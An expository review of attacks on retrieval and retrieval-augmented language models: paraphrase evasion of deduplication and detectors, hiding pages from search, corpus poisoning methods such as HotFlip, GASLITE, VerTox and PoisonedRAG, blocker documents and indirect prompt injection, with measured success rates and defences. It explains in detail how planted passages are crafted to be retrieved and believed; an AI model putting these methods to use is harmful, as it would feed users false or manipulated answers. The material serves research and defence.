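Developers remove near-duplicates from training data so that a model isn't trained on the same text too often. A simple filter looks for long runs of identical words, which a paraphrase breaks up. An embedding filter can catch some paraphrases, but only if its similarity threshold is low enough. In Frias's audit of rewritten instructions, a threshold low enough to catch every faithful rewrite would also have flagged as duplicates more than four fifths of the instructions whose meaning had changed.

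Missed copies do more damage when they contain benchmark questions, because training on the questions inflates a model's score. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues showed that paraphrased and translated test questions got past the usual checks for matching text. A model with 13 billion parameters that trained on such questions scored about as well as GPT-4, then the leading model. The higher score is evidence that the rewording preserved the content needed to answer the original questions. Yang and colleagues proposed having a language model compare suspicious pairs, and used this method to find that two public training datasets overlapped with 8 to 18 percent of HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

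Searching for copies can also reveal whether a text came from a particular AI service. Krishna and colleagues proposed this in 2023, after finding that paraphrases defeated most other detectors. The provider stores a vector for every output of its model. Given a suspicious text with vector y′, it computes the highest cosine similarity to any stored vector yᵢ and reports a match if

maxᵢ cos(y′, yᵢ) > T

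They tried the method with P-SP embeddings and with BM25, a much older search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. To test it, they built DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters, and set every detector to flag 1 percent of human-written texts. The table shows the percentage of answers from GPT2-XL, a small language model, that each detector caught. Both searches used a database of 9,000 answers from three models.

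| Detector | Original answers | Heavily paraphrased answers |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words) | 100.0 | 55.8 |
| DetectGPT (a test of how probable the wording is) | 74.9 | 7.6 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 59.2 | 32.7 |
| Search with P-SP embeddings | 100.0 | 75.4 |
| Search with BM25 | 100.0 | 95.2 |

P-SP missed a quarter of the paraphrases, although it had scored nearly all of them as faithful when used to check their meaning. This can happen because T, the threshold for matching a stored answer, is higher than the threshold for counting a paraphrase as faithful. A human answer to the same question can also resemble a stored answer, so T has to be high enough to exclude almost all human answers, and a good paraphrase can score below it. BM25 probably did better because DIPPER replaced only about 60 percent of the words, even at its heaviest setting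 in this test. In a translation, BM25 would find almost no words to match.

Krishna and colleagues then enlarged the database from one million texts to 15 million. BM25's detection rate for paraphrases fell only from 98.3 to 97.3 percent on book-style text, but from 90.0 to 80.4 percent on Wikipedia-style text. Short texts were much harder to detect. The rate was under 25 percent at 20 words, and most of the improvement from added length came by 50 words.

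The proposal was partly a reply to Sadasivan and colleagues, who had proved, also in 2023, that as AI-written text becomes more like human text, even the best possible detector gets closer to guessing. Krishna and colleagues answered that the proof doesn't apply to a search for copies, which works however human the text looks. They are right, but only the provider can run the search, it reveals something about users' private conversations, and it can't cover models that people run on their own computers.

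The search is also vulnerable to paraphrasing. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut the accuracy of this kind of detection by 75 percent. Krishna and colleagues had warned that repeated paraphrasing changes the meaning too much. If they are right, some of that drop comes from texts that no longer meant the same as the originals, and these should not count as missed matches.

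Some newer statistical detectors are less affected by paraphrase. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested Fast-DetectGPT, a successor to DetectGPT, on 100 human and 100 machine-written documents. The chance that it scored a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text was 0.95 for the original machine texts and 0.96 after a paraphrase attack. This measure averages over all thresholds, so it can't be compared directly with detection rates at 1 percent false alarms, but it suggests that the collapse seen in 2023 was not inevitable. Paraphrasing every document before scoring it, as a defense against an attacker's edits, lowered the figure for the original texts from 0.95 to 0.81, because a paraphraser leaves its own style on both human and machine text.

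### Hiding a document from search

An attacker may want a page to stay online but never appear in search results. A company might want this for a paragraph criticising it on a public wiki. An early study, *One word at a time* (2020), looked for the smallest changes to a document's words that would lower its rank for a known query. It penalised changes to words that appeared in the query, to keep the document relevant.

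In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who knows much less. This attacker can read and slightly edit one document but doesn't know the queries, the other documents or the embedding model. Their method, DQ-A, adds a short string of tokens and leaves the original text intact. They altered every correct document in four subject areas of the BRIGHT reasoning benchmark and ran the searches again. The table gives the percentage of correct documents among the first 50 results, averaged over the four areas.

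| Embedding model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct | 44.2 | 37.5 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 39.6 | 35.4 |
| Jina v3 | 43.4 | 40.8 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 42.8 | 40.5 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 41.9 | 39.9 |
| Granite R2 | 33.4 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.3 | 32.9 |

Even on the most vulnerable model, recall fell by only about 15 percent of its original value, so the attack can't reliably hide any particular document. It is notable because the same added string affected several models that the attacker had never seen. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way good embedding models all cluster texts on the same topic. A string that pushes a document out of its cluster in one model is likely to do so in another. They suggest that the developers of Qwen3-Embedding may have trained it to resist added text, but didn't test this.

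Simply asking a language model to write text that would hide the document raised average recall on all seven models instead of lowering it, probably because the added text was about the document's subject.

A reranker can't bring back a document that the first search has dropped. Li and colleagues tried two combinations of embedding model and reranker, and the quality of the final ranking fell in 23 of 24 comparisons. Most defences for retrieval systems check the results for suspicious documents, so they miss a document that has been hidden from the results. Filters for improbable text, which might detect the added string, also proved insufficient, and Li and colleagues knew of no defence that worked. A human editor might still spot the odd string on a wiki page and delete it. Li and colleagues also warn that ordinary edits may accidentally push a page out of the results in a similar way.

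## How planted documents get retrieved

Corpus poisoning means adding crafted documents to a searched collection so that the search returns them for queries the attacker targets. It leaves the embedding model unchanged, unlike training-data poisoning, which corrupts the examples a model learns from and leaves the damage in its weights. A planted document can do harm from the time the system indexes it until it is removed from the collection.

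Many collections include text from strangers. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, post on Reddit or publish a web page, and a company's own database may contain messages from customers. A collection that only trusted staff can add to is much harder to poison.

A planted document p appears in the top k results for a query q if

s(q, p) > t_k(q)

where t_k(q) is the score of the k-th best genuine document. An attacker who can't read the collection doesn't know t_k(q), so the safest plan is to make s(q, p) as high as possible. How high it can go depends largely on what the attacker knows about the queries.

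### What the attacker knows

Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish three levels of knowledge:

- **The exact query.** The attacker knows the wording of a question that someone will ask, and writes a document for it.
- **The topic.** The attacker has some sample questions about Harry Potter, say, and wants the document to appear when other people ask different questions about him. Most search-engine spam works at this level, because a promoter can guess what people are interested in but not how they will phrase it.
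- **Almost nothing.** The attacker has a broad sample of queries on all subjects and wants the document to appear as often as possible.

Most experiments give the attacker white-box access to the embedding model to find the worst case. Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that this is also realistic, since seven of the ten best retrieval models on a public leaderboard in September 2025 were open.

### The first broad attack and its reproduction

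Early attacks, such as the collisions that Song and colleagues produced in 2020, targeted one query at a time. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), Zhong, Huang and colleagues tested whether a few passages could rank highly for many queries, including ones the attacker had never seen. They adapted HotFlip, a 2018 method that uses a model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes with its input) to estimate which word replacements will raise a score. They added the resulting passages to Natural Questions, a benchmark with about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and counted the test queries for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20.

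A single planted passage succeeded on 84 percent of queries against Contriever, a model trained without labelled search data. Supervised models, which learn from questions paired with correct passages, were harder to attack. But with 500 planted passages, less than 0.02 percent of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the queries for every model that Zhong and colleagues tested at that scale. The passages made for Contriever also worked in other collections. Fifty of them, based on Natural Questions, reached the top 20 for 94 percent of questions in a financial collection. None of the passages worked against BM25, an older method that matches words.

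Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the same code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions test queries for which a planted passage ranked in the top 20.

| Embedding model | 1 passage, 2023 | 1 passage, rerun | 50 passages, 2023 | 50 passages, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 80.1 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
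| Contriever-ms | 0.5 | 48.4 | 80.9 | 96.0 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 7.0 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 34.5 |

The rerun reproduced the main finding, but not the figures for Contriever-ms, a version of Contriever with further training on the MS MARCO search benchmark. Li and colleagues suspect that the original 0.5 percent was a typing error, but got no reply when they wrote to ask. A single typing error can't explain the whole difference, because the rerun gave higher figures for this model in all six of its tests. With 50 passages on MS MARCO, the success rate was 95 percent, compared with the 35 percent originally reported. The 2023 figures therefore greatly overstated how much safer ordinary supervised training had made Contriever. The rerun also found DPR-nq less vulnerable than reported, although it ran the tests with 50 passages only once.

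Li and colleagues also tried an attack that used no queries. They aimed each planted passage at the middle of a cluster of documents, where a hub would lie. In two small collections, they planted passages amounting to 0.01 percent of the documents, or about one passage in the smaller collection and six in the larger. These passages reached the top 20 for over 80 percent of queries on both Contriever models. The same attack had almost no effect on the DPR models or on Dragon+, a newer model.

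### Why one average is target enough

The reproduction also cut the time needed to make a passage from four hours to 15 minutes. Instead of comparing the passage with many queries separately, Li and colleagues compared it with the average of their vectors. GASLITE, the attack that Ben-Tov and Sharif developed, rests on the same idea. If the target queries have vectors q₁ to qₙ, with average μ, and the planted passage has vector p, then

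(1/n) Σ qᵢ·p = ((1/n) Σ qᵢ)·p = μ·p

The passage with the highest average score is therefore the one with the highest dot product with μ. The attacker can search for text that matches this one vector instead of hundreds of queries, and can calculate μ without knowing anything about the collection.

Suppose two queries have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. Their average is (0.8, 0.4), which becomes about (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to length one. This vector has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with both queries. If the best genuine passage for each query scores 0.8, a planted passage with this vector ranks first for both, even though the queries are not especially alike.

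As with hubs, if all vectors have length one, the highest average score a passage can get across a set of queries is ‖μ‖, the square root of the queries' average similarity to one another. If questions on one topic have an average similarity of 0.5, the best possible passage averages 0.71. If questions on all subjects have an average similarity of 0.1, it averages only 0.32, and genuine answers will usually score higher. A narrow topic is therefore much easier to attack than all subjects at once. An attacker who can plant several passages can aim each one at a group of similar queries.

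A passage can be similar to the average and still not be retrieved. One that scores 0.70 on ten queries won't appear for any of them if each has enough genuine passages at 0.75 to fill the results. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments, though, the number of successful queries rose with similarity to the average. They proved that choosing the best set of several planted vectors is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly, so practical attacks have to approximate. They also calculated how often a vector pointing exactly along the average would succeed, even if no text has that vector. GASLITE's passages achieved most of that success, so having to use real words limited the attack very little.

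### How far a few passages reach

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested their attack, GASLITE, on nine open embedding models using MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages. Every planted passage opened with a fixed message, such as a toxic statement or a negative remark about the topic, and GASLITE generated only the text after it. For the two harder levels of attacker knowledge, they tested with queries that the attack hadn't used.

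| The attacker knows | Planted passages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | First place for all 50 queries, on all nine models |
| The topic | 10 | Top ten for more than half of unseen queries, on six of nine models |
| Almost nothing | 100 | Top ten for about 5 to 20 percent of unseen queries, on most models |

When the attacker knew the exact query, the planted message alone never reached the top ten results. Padding it with copies of the query put it in the top ten for 31 to 96 percent of queries, depending on the model. Zhong and colleagues' HotFlip attack did so for 27 to 100 percent, and on some models it did worse than padding. A model that resists HotFlip may therefore still fail against a stronger attack.

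The results in the middle row come from eight topics, and ten planted passages among 8.8 million is about one in 880,000. Even on the three models where the attack reached the top ten for fewer than half of the queries, a planted passage was almost always in the top hundred, so a reranker that chooses from a long list would have to reject it. An attacker who didn't know the topic achieved nothing on most models with one passage, but calculations with ideal vectors suggested that a thousand passages would do considerably better than a hundred.

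The nine models were all small, but the results were similar on three newer ones, including two built on language models. When GASLITE targeted an exact query, it reached the top ten every time on all three. When it targeted a topic, two of them were about as vulnerable as the average of the original nine, and Stella, the largest at 1.5 billion parameters, was slightly less vulnerable.

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the attack outside a benchmark, using the OpenWebUI set-up described earlier. They inserted the ten Harry Potter passages they had made with MS MARCO queries, unchanged, into the first book. When the application split the books, it sometimes joined part of a planted passage to Rowling's text. The search still placed planted text among its three results for 65 percent of 20 new questions, compared with 5 percent for the message alone. The language model's answer was negative about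 Harry for 35 percent of the questions. The percentages are rough because there were so few questions, but the test shows that an attacker can reuse passages made for other queries and another collection.

In the second test, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a brand of phone and planted ten passages promoting it in MS MARCO, alongside 200 passages promoting real competitors. Ordinary promotional text never appeared in the top ten for unseen questions about buying a phone. With GASLITE's additions, the brand appeared for 76 percent of those questions. The iPhone appeared for 75 percent, with about 115,000 passages mentioning it or Apple.

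### Why the message does not spoil the match

Adding an unrelated message to a passage often doesn't pull its vector away from the query and lower its score. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied why in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*. They planted documents that combined a medical question with added material, such as invented personal data or a false diagnosis, and tested 225 combinations of three medical collections, three embedding models, five sets of questions and five kinds of added material. In each combination, the planted document ranked in the top two results for 58 to 100 percent of the questions.

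Their explanation is geometric. Let f(q) be the question's vector and f(q + p) the vector of the question followed by the added text p. If the question and the added text have nearly perpendicular vectors, then

f(q + p) ≈ f(q) + v, with v·f(q) ≈ 0

so the added text moves the vector sideways, roughly at right angles to the question. Taking the dot product with f(q) gives

f(q)·f(q + p) ≈ f(q)·f(q) + f(q)·v ≈ f(q)·f(q)

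and the score stays close to the score that the question has with itself. When Xian and colleagues measured the direction of the shift on two models, it averaged between 92 and 99 degrees from the question's vector. The dot product changed by less than 5 percent.

This argument holds for the dot product but not for cosine similarity, which divides by length. A shift v perpendicular to f(q) leaves the dot product unchanged but makes the vector longer, which lowers the cosine. If v is as long as f(q), the cosine falls from 1 to 1/√2, about 0.71.

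Even then the planted document may outrank genuine ones, because genuine documents are often far from the questions they answer. On Contriever, the angle between a medical question and its five best textbook passages averaged about 70 degrees (a cosine of 0.34). On MedCPT, a model made for medical search, it averaged between 41 and 53 degrees (a cosine of roughly 0.75 to 0.60), so a planted document has to be closer to the question to outrank them. A textbook passage covers many things besides the answer to one question, while the planted document contains the question itself.

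The attack also worked when GPT-4 rephrased the questions. Planted documents still reached the first two results about 80 percent of the time in most combinations. An attacker therefore often doesn't need to know the exact query, at least in fields like medicine, where many people ask much the same thing.

### Why some models are easier to fool

Contriever's weakness comes partly from its use of the dot product, which gives longer vectors higher scores. Li and colleagues found that, in one collection, the Contriever vectors of their planted passages had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. At those lengths, a planted passage with a cosine of 0.16 to the query scores as high as an ordinary passage with a cosine of 0.80.

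Scoring by dot product allows a planted passage to rank highly because its vector is very long, but the attacker still has to find text that the model maps to such a vector. Dragon+ also uses the dot product, and its vectors for planted passages were only 8 percent longer than those for ordinary ones (70.87 against 65.65). Ben-Tov and Sharif saw a similar contrast between Contriever and a version of MPNet, but don't know which feature of the models explains it.

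Many papers on corpus poisoning have tested mainly on Contriever, but a high success rate there is weak evidence that an attack would work on other models. Contriever scores passages by dot product, and attackers can make its vectors unusually long. Its original version also wasn't trained on MS MARCO, the dataset on which attackers often test it. On topic queries, one GASLITE passage reached Contriever's top ten every time, and even padding a passage with sample queries worked, though it failed on the other models.

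More recent tests confirm that Contriever is unusually vulnerable. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) applied HotFlip, with white-box access and 50 planted passages, to eight models on three benchmarks. Planted passages reached the top 20 for 89 to 99 percent of queries on Contriever, but for 0 to 44 percent on the six models built on large language models. On one of the six, a GTE model with seven billion parameters, no planted passage reached the top 20 for any query. HotFlip is a weaker attack than GASLITE, however, so this result doesn't show how well GASLITE would work on the same model. Within the Qwen3 family of embedding models, the attack succeeded less often on the largest model than on the smallest, with success falling from 25 to 11 percent on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents.

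Ben-Tov and Sharif found that among models using cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, those with unevenly spread embeddings were easier to attack. Toxic statements and unrelated queries had an average similarity of 0.69 in E5 and 0.02 in MiniLM, which was consistently harder to attack on topics. One possible reason is that a narrow cone of embeddings makes ‖μ‖ larger in the formula for the ideal passage. But crowding also raises the scores of the genuine passages that the planted one has to beat, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether a narrow cone helps the attacker overall.

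A correlation across nine models also can't show that spreading the embeddings out would make a model safer. Only five of the models use cosine similarity, and those five also differ in training data, architecture and how they combine token vectors. Some of the nine are close relatives, such as the two versions of Contriever, so they aren't fully independent evidence. With so few models, any feature that E5 has and MiniLM lacks could produce the same pattern. The correlation is still a reason to test unevenly spread models more carefully.

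*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reports that, across seven models, excluding Contriever, the average similarity between random documents correlated strongly with the success of poisoning on MS MARCO (r = 0.91), but it found no such clear link on its other two benchmarks. The researchers then trained a small Qwen3 model to spread its embeddings more evenly. The average similarity between documents fell from 0.80 to 0.14 and search quality stayed the same, but the model became no better at handling misspelt or reworded queries, a weakness that had also been associated with uneven embeddings. They didn't repeat the poisoning attack on the new model, so nobody has yet tested directly whether uneven embeddings cause the vulnerability to poisoning.

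### When the attacker cannot inspect the model

For several years, keeping the embedding model secret seemed to offer good protection. Zhong and colleagues found that passages made for one model worked against a closely related one on fewer than 0.5 percent of queries, and never against models from other families. Li and colleagues also found mostly zero success across models. In the 2026 test of eight models, success stayed below 1 percent for every pair of models, even when the target was Contriever. These passages were strings of odd words that exploited peculiarities of one model that others didn't share.

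Planted text transfers better when it reads more naturally. In *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) searched among vectors instead of swapping words one at a time. Their method starts from an existing document and looks for a text with different words but nearly the same vector. It doesn't need to know any queries. A second network turns the chosen vectors back into text. This took about two minutes per document, roughly a quarter of the time that the fastest version of HotFlip needed.

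The new method's texts are still nonsense to a reader, but they have much lower perplexity than HotFlip's. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, with lower values for more natural wording. On one benchmark it was 189 for the new method and 6,033 for HotFlip. On most datasets the new texts also did better than HotFlip's against models they weren't made for. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable when the attacker has the model, which is fair for the top 50 results. In the top ten, which people are more likely to read, the new method had a lower success rate than HotFlip on all six datasets, for example 49 against 77 percent on Natural Questions.

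*VerTox* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, September 2026) showed that attacks using fluent text can transfer almost completely from one embedding model to others. Huang and colleagues trained small language models to write passages that answer a given query with false information. The training reward was increased for outranking the best genuine passage and for contradicting it, and reduced for copying the query. The ranking scores came from SimLM, an open embedding model. They then tested the passages on other models, including Cohere's embed-english-v3.0, whose weights are not public.

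The table gives the percentage of queries for which a single planted passage ranked first, averaged over eight datasets. The range for VerTox covers three writers.

| Ranking model | HotFlip | Asking an ordinary language model | VerTox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 1 | 66 | 84–89 |
| RepLLaMA (embeddings from a large language model) | 1 | 55 | 80–84 |
| BGE-base (embeddings from a small model) | 0 | 54 | 74–82 |
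| RankLLaMA (a reranker) | 0 | 49 | 58–68 |

The attacker in this test knows the exact query and can see the current top result. Huang and colleagues didn't try topic queries or test any defences, and Cohere has since replaced the tested model with newer versions. The result doesn't contradict the earlier cases where attacks failed to carry over, because those mostly used gibberish aimed at queries the attacker hadn't seen.

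The middle column may matter most. An ordinary language model with eight billion parameters was given the query, the top passage and an instruction to alter the facts, and its passages ranked first on Cohere's model two times out of three. The language model had no special training and no access to any embedding model. Huang and colleagues found the attack harder when the genuine passage already answered the query directly and concisely. This fits the large distances that Xian and colleagues measured between questions and textbook passages. A text written to answer a particular question, true or false, has an advantage over one written for another purpose.

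GASLITE's nonsense text ranks highly because a particular model places it near the target queries, and a better model might not. A fluent false answer is relevant to the question, so any embedding model that works well will give it a high score. More robust training could make attacks like GASLITE harder, but it would not enable the model to detect false answers.

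## What a planted document does to answers and agents

A search can return a planted document without affecting the answer, because the language model also receives genuine passages and may have learned the right answer in training. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), whose attack later studies use as a baseline, therefore distinguishes two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the planted text ranks among the top k results for the target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer when that text is in its input.

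A planted text that meets only one condition has little effect. The table compares several kinds of planted text on Natural Questions, with five planted texts and five retrieved passages per question.

| Planted texts | Share of the five results (%) | Attacker's answer given (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself and nothing else | 100 | 3 |
| Nonsense passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method | 99 | 1 |
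| Strings made only to control the model's output | 0 | 2 |
| A false statement | 48 | 69 |
| A false statement with text that matches the question (PoisonedRAG) | 96 | 97 |

False statements without the extra matching text filled only 48 percent of the places in the five results but succeeded on 69 percent of the questions, because one planted text can be enough. On HotpotQA, they filled 99 percent of the places and did as well as the full attack, so the matching text isn't always necessary.

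### When the two rates can be multiplied

In the Harry Potter test described earlier, planted text reached the model for 65 percent of the questions, and 35 percent of the answers turned negative. With 20 questions, that means 13 retrievals and 7 negative answers. If all seven followed a retrieval, which is likely because no answer was negative before the poisoning, the planted text worked in 7 of 13 cases, or 54 percent. Then

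P(retrieved and effective) = P(retrieved) × P(effective, given retrieved) = 0.65 × 0.54 ≈ 0.35

This product is correct whether or not the two stages are independent, because the 54 percent is a share of only the questions for which the search returned planted text.

If a tester measures the stages separately, multiplying their success rates can mislead unless the stages are independent. Suppose the tester gives the planted document directly to the model for all 20 questions, and it changes 11 answers (55 percent). Multiplying 0.65 by 0.55 predicts about seven successes in the full system. But the 13 questions where the document is retrieved and the 11 where it changes the answer could overlap on anywhere from 4 to 11 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 20 to 55 percent. It will be higher than predicted if the same questions are vulnerable at both stages. This can happen when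 the collection has no good genuine answer, because the planted document then has little competition in the ranking and nothing else in the model's context contradicts it.

### From five planted texts to one

Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three benchmarks, whose collections hold between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages. The attacker could neither read the collection nor query the language model. With PaLM 2, then a leading Google model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97, 99 and 91 percent of the questions. GPT-4 was about as vulnerable, at 97, 93 and 92 percent. The planted texts appeared in the results for 0.3 percent of 1,000 other questions and changed none of the answers, so an operator who monitors only general accuracy wouldn't notice the attack.

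Planting five texts favoured the attacker because the system retrieved only five passages, which left the model with almost no genuine passage to compare them with. The attack's success rate fell to between 44 and 54 percent when only one of the five retrieved passages was planted, and was 78 to 84 percent when three were.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber the retrieved passages that contain the correct answer. The attack still succeeded about half the time when only one of the five retrieved texts was planted, perhaps because the other four were often on the right subject but did not contain the answer.

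*Confundo* (2026) argues that attacks tested on unaltered text matter less in practice than their success rates suggest, because real systems don't index documents verbatim. The Harry Potter test is some evidence against this, since planted passages still worked after the application split them up. *Confundo* also presents a stronger attack. *Cordon-MAS* (2026), a paper on defences, describes it as training a model to write texts that stay effective after preprocessing, reranking and paraphrasing.

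Rerankers make the older attacks much less successful. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) repeated several of them on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B as the language model. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 73 percent without a reranker to between 32 and 35 percent with one, even though the rerankers had been trained only on ordinary documents. The success rate of planted texts that simply told the model what to answer fell from 67 percent to under 5 percent.

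Part of the improvement comes from a step before reranking. Many planted texts rank highly because they contain the user's question, so Yang and colleagues removed that advantage by adding the question to every candidate passage. They also note that a reranker can detect when an inserted question doesn't fit the surrounding text. But when they designed planted texts to get past the reranker, the attack worked again, even with a single document. This agrees with the earlier result that fluent false answers often ranked first even with a reranker.

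### More passages and competing documents

Retrieving more passages gives the model more genuine text, but it also makes a planted document more likely to be included. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages, their five planted texts made up only a tenth of the input. The attack still succeeded on 41 percent of HotpotQA questions, down from 99 percent with five passages.

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 combinations of settings. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance that a planted one was among them by 9 percentage points. Adding a second, clean copy of the collection lowered the attack's success by about 4 points, and poisoning that copy as well raised it by about 6. These are averages over very different systems, and the effect of extra passages depended strongly on the search method and the questions.

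Genuine passages sometimes don't dilute the planted text. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted one text of at most 100 words that named the correct answer and dismissed it as a mistake. With Mistral-7B, an open model, the attack succeeded 87 percent of the time when the planted text was the only passage and 93 percent when 19 genuine passages accompanied it. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 86 and 83 percent. The researchers think the text remains persuasive because it already explains why other sources disagree with it. They ran this test only on these two small models.

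### Do newer models resist more?

Zhurekbay and colleagues also compared five kinds of planted text on eight language models, using 300 questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. In each case, the attacker planted one text and the system retrieved five passages. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of responses that contained the attacker's answer, averaged over three benchmarks.

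| The planted text | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a wrong answer (PoisonedRAG) | 67 | 34 | 54 | 41 | 43 |
| Supports it with invented authorities | 85 | 52 | 63 | 38 | 44 |
| Dismisses the right answer as a mistake | 90 | 52 | 69 | 40 | 52 |
| Calls the right answer out of date | 77 | 46 | 84 | 79 | 52 |
| Injects a direct instruction | 49 | 45 | 94 | 55 | 37 |

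On average, attacks succeeded 12 to 30 percentage points less often against the four more capable models in the study than against the four cheaper ones, depending on the kind of text. But newer models were not always more resistant, as every kind of text misled GPT-5.2 more often than it misled the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.5, the newest model tested, did better than GPT-5.2 on every kind of text but still accepted a false update 79 percent of the time.

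A model can check an invented authority or a supposed mistake against what it learned in training, but it can't check whether a fact has changed since then. Zhurekbay and colleagues use this to explain why false updates succeed. The explanation fits the figures, but they didn't test it separately.

The scoring probably makes the models look somewhat more vulnerable than they are. A response counts as a success for the attacker if the wrong answer appears anywhere in it, even if the model mentions that answer only to reject it. When Zou and colleagues checked responses by hand, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97 to 92 percent. The difference could be larger for a newer model that describes both sides when sources conflict.

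A model's size also doesn't reliably predict how often it gives the attacker's answer. Pereira and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, gave that answer 17 points more often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Llama declined to answer more often, so part of its advantage may come from giving no answer when the passages look doubtful.

### Will a capable model notice a bad document?

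People who think the danger is small often argue that a capable model will recognise a false document. Even older models sometimes did. GPT-3.5 answered correctly in one of Zou and colleagues' cases, where the planted text gave a false name for a chemical ion but also happened to mention the real one.

Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests of defences provide stronger evidence. One defence tells the model to be sceptical of the retrieved passages, and another asks it to reconcile them with its own knowledge before it answers. The table shows the success rate of false updates, again averaged over three benchmarks.

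| Model | No defence | Told to be sceptical | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77 | 72 | 51 |
| GPT-5-mini | 77 | 29 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 24 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52 | 14 | 49 |

GPT-5.2 could evidently identify most of the false updates, but it rarely did so unless told to. This is understandable, because operators usually want the model to rely on the documents. Zou and colleagues, for example, instructed their model to answer from the retrieved passages, so a model that repeated a planted claim was following its instructions.

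The 6 percent is also a best case, because the benchmark questions are about public facts, many of which GPT-5.2 must have learned in training. A model that has never seen a company's leave policy can't tell from its own knowledge that someone has altered it, and people use RAG mainly to supply facts the model lacks. Zhurekbay and colleagues measured only how often the attacker's answer appeared, so their figures don't show how often the same defence would make a model reject true updates.

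Other researchers treat reluctance to follow the documents as a fault. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) gave models fixed, genuine evidence and searched for rewordings of the question that made them depart from it. GPT-5-mini's faithfulness to the evidence fell by up to 50 percent. The rewordings were chosen as worst cases, but they show that a model's use of evidence can change for reasons unrelated to whether the evidence is true. Training a model to follow documents more faithfully would correct that fault but could also make planted documents more effective, unless the model also learned which documents to trust.

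The claim therefore holds for some models on some questions, particularly when the operator asks for a check and the model can already answer correctly without retrieval. It is weakest for private, recent or changing information.

A program simpler than the language model might detect some planted texts that the model accepts. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues found in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that PoisonedRAG's texts repeat words from the question and answer unusually often. The attacker needs some of that repetition to meet both conditions, but a short, direct, true answer might show the same pattern.

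### Refusals, changed tone and obeyed instructions

An attacker may want the system to give no answer. In *Machine Against the RAG* (2025), Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov study "blocker documents", which make a system refuse a question it could otherwise answer. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe the attack as aiming a single planted passage at one known question. A company could use such a document, for example, to stop a shopping assistant from answering questions about a product recall. The attack could work even if the system also retrieved the genuine recall notice.

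A model that declines to answer whenever its sources conflict will repeat fewer false answers, but an attacker may be able to make it refuse just by creating a conflict. When a model refuses outright, the user at least knows that something is missing. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies attacks that instead cause what it calls soft failures.

A change of tone, like the one in the Harry Potter test, can be harder to detect than a false fact, because a user who asks how other characters see Harry has no single correct answer to check the response against. The same would be true of a user who asks for a product recommendation. Ben-Tov and Sharif had GPT-4 judge the tone of the answers and then checked its judgements by hand.

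Xian and colleagues say the possible consequences in medicine include harmful treatment advice, exposure of personal data and the bypassing of a model's safety rules. But the high success rates from their 225 combinations measure only retrieval, not how often a model would pass on the bad advice.

Planted text can also contain an instruction that the model follows. This attack is called indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives in a document instead of the user's message. The model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens. It has to distinguish commands from reference material by their content, and it can get this wrong.

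The embedding model helps a planted passage reach the language model by giving it a high score for resembling the question, whether or not the passage contains a command. A more robust embedding model could keep some of these passages out, but the same instruction could also reach the language model through an email or web page that it opens directly. Even a complete defense against prompt injection would not stop false statements, because they contain no command for the language model to ignore.

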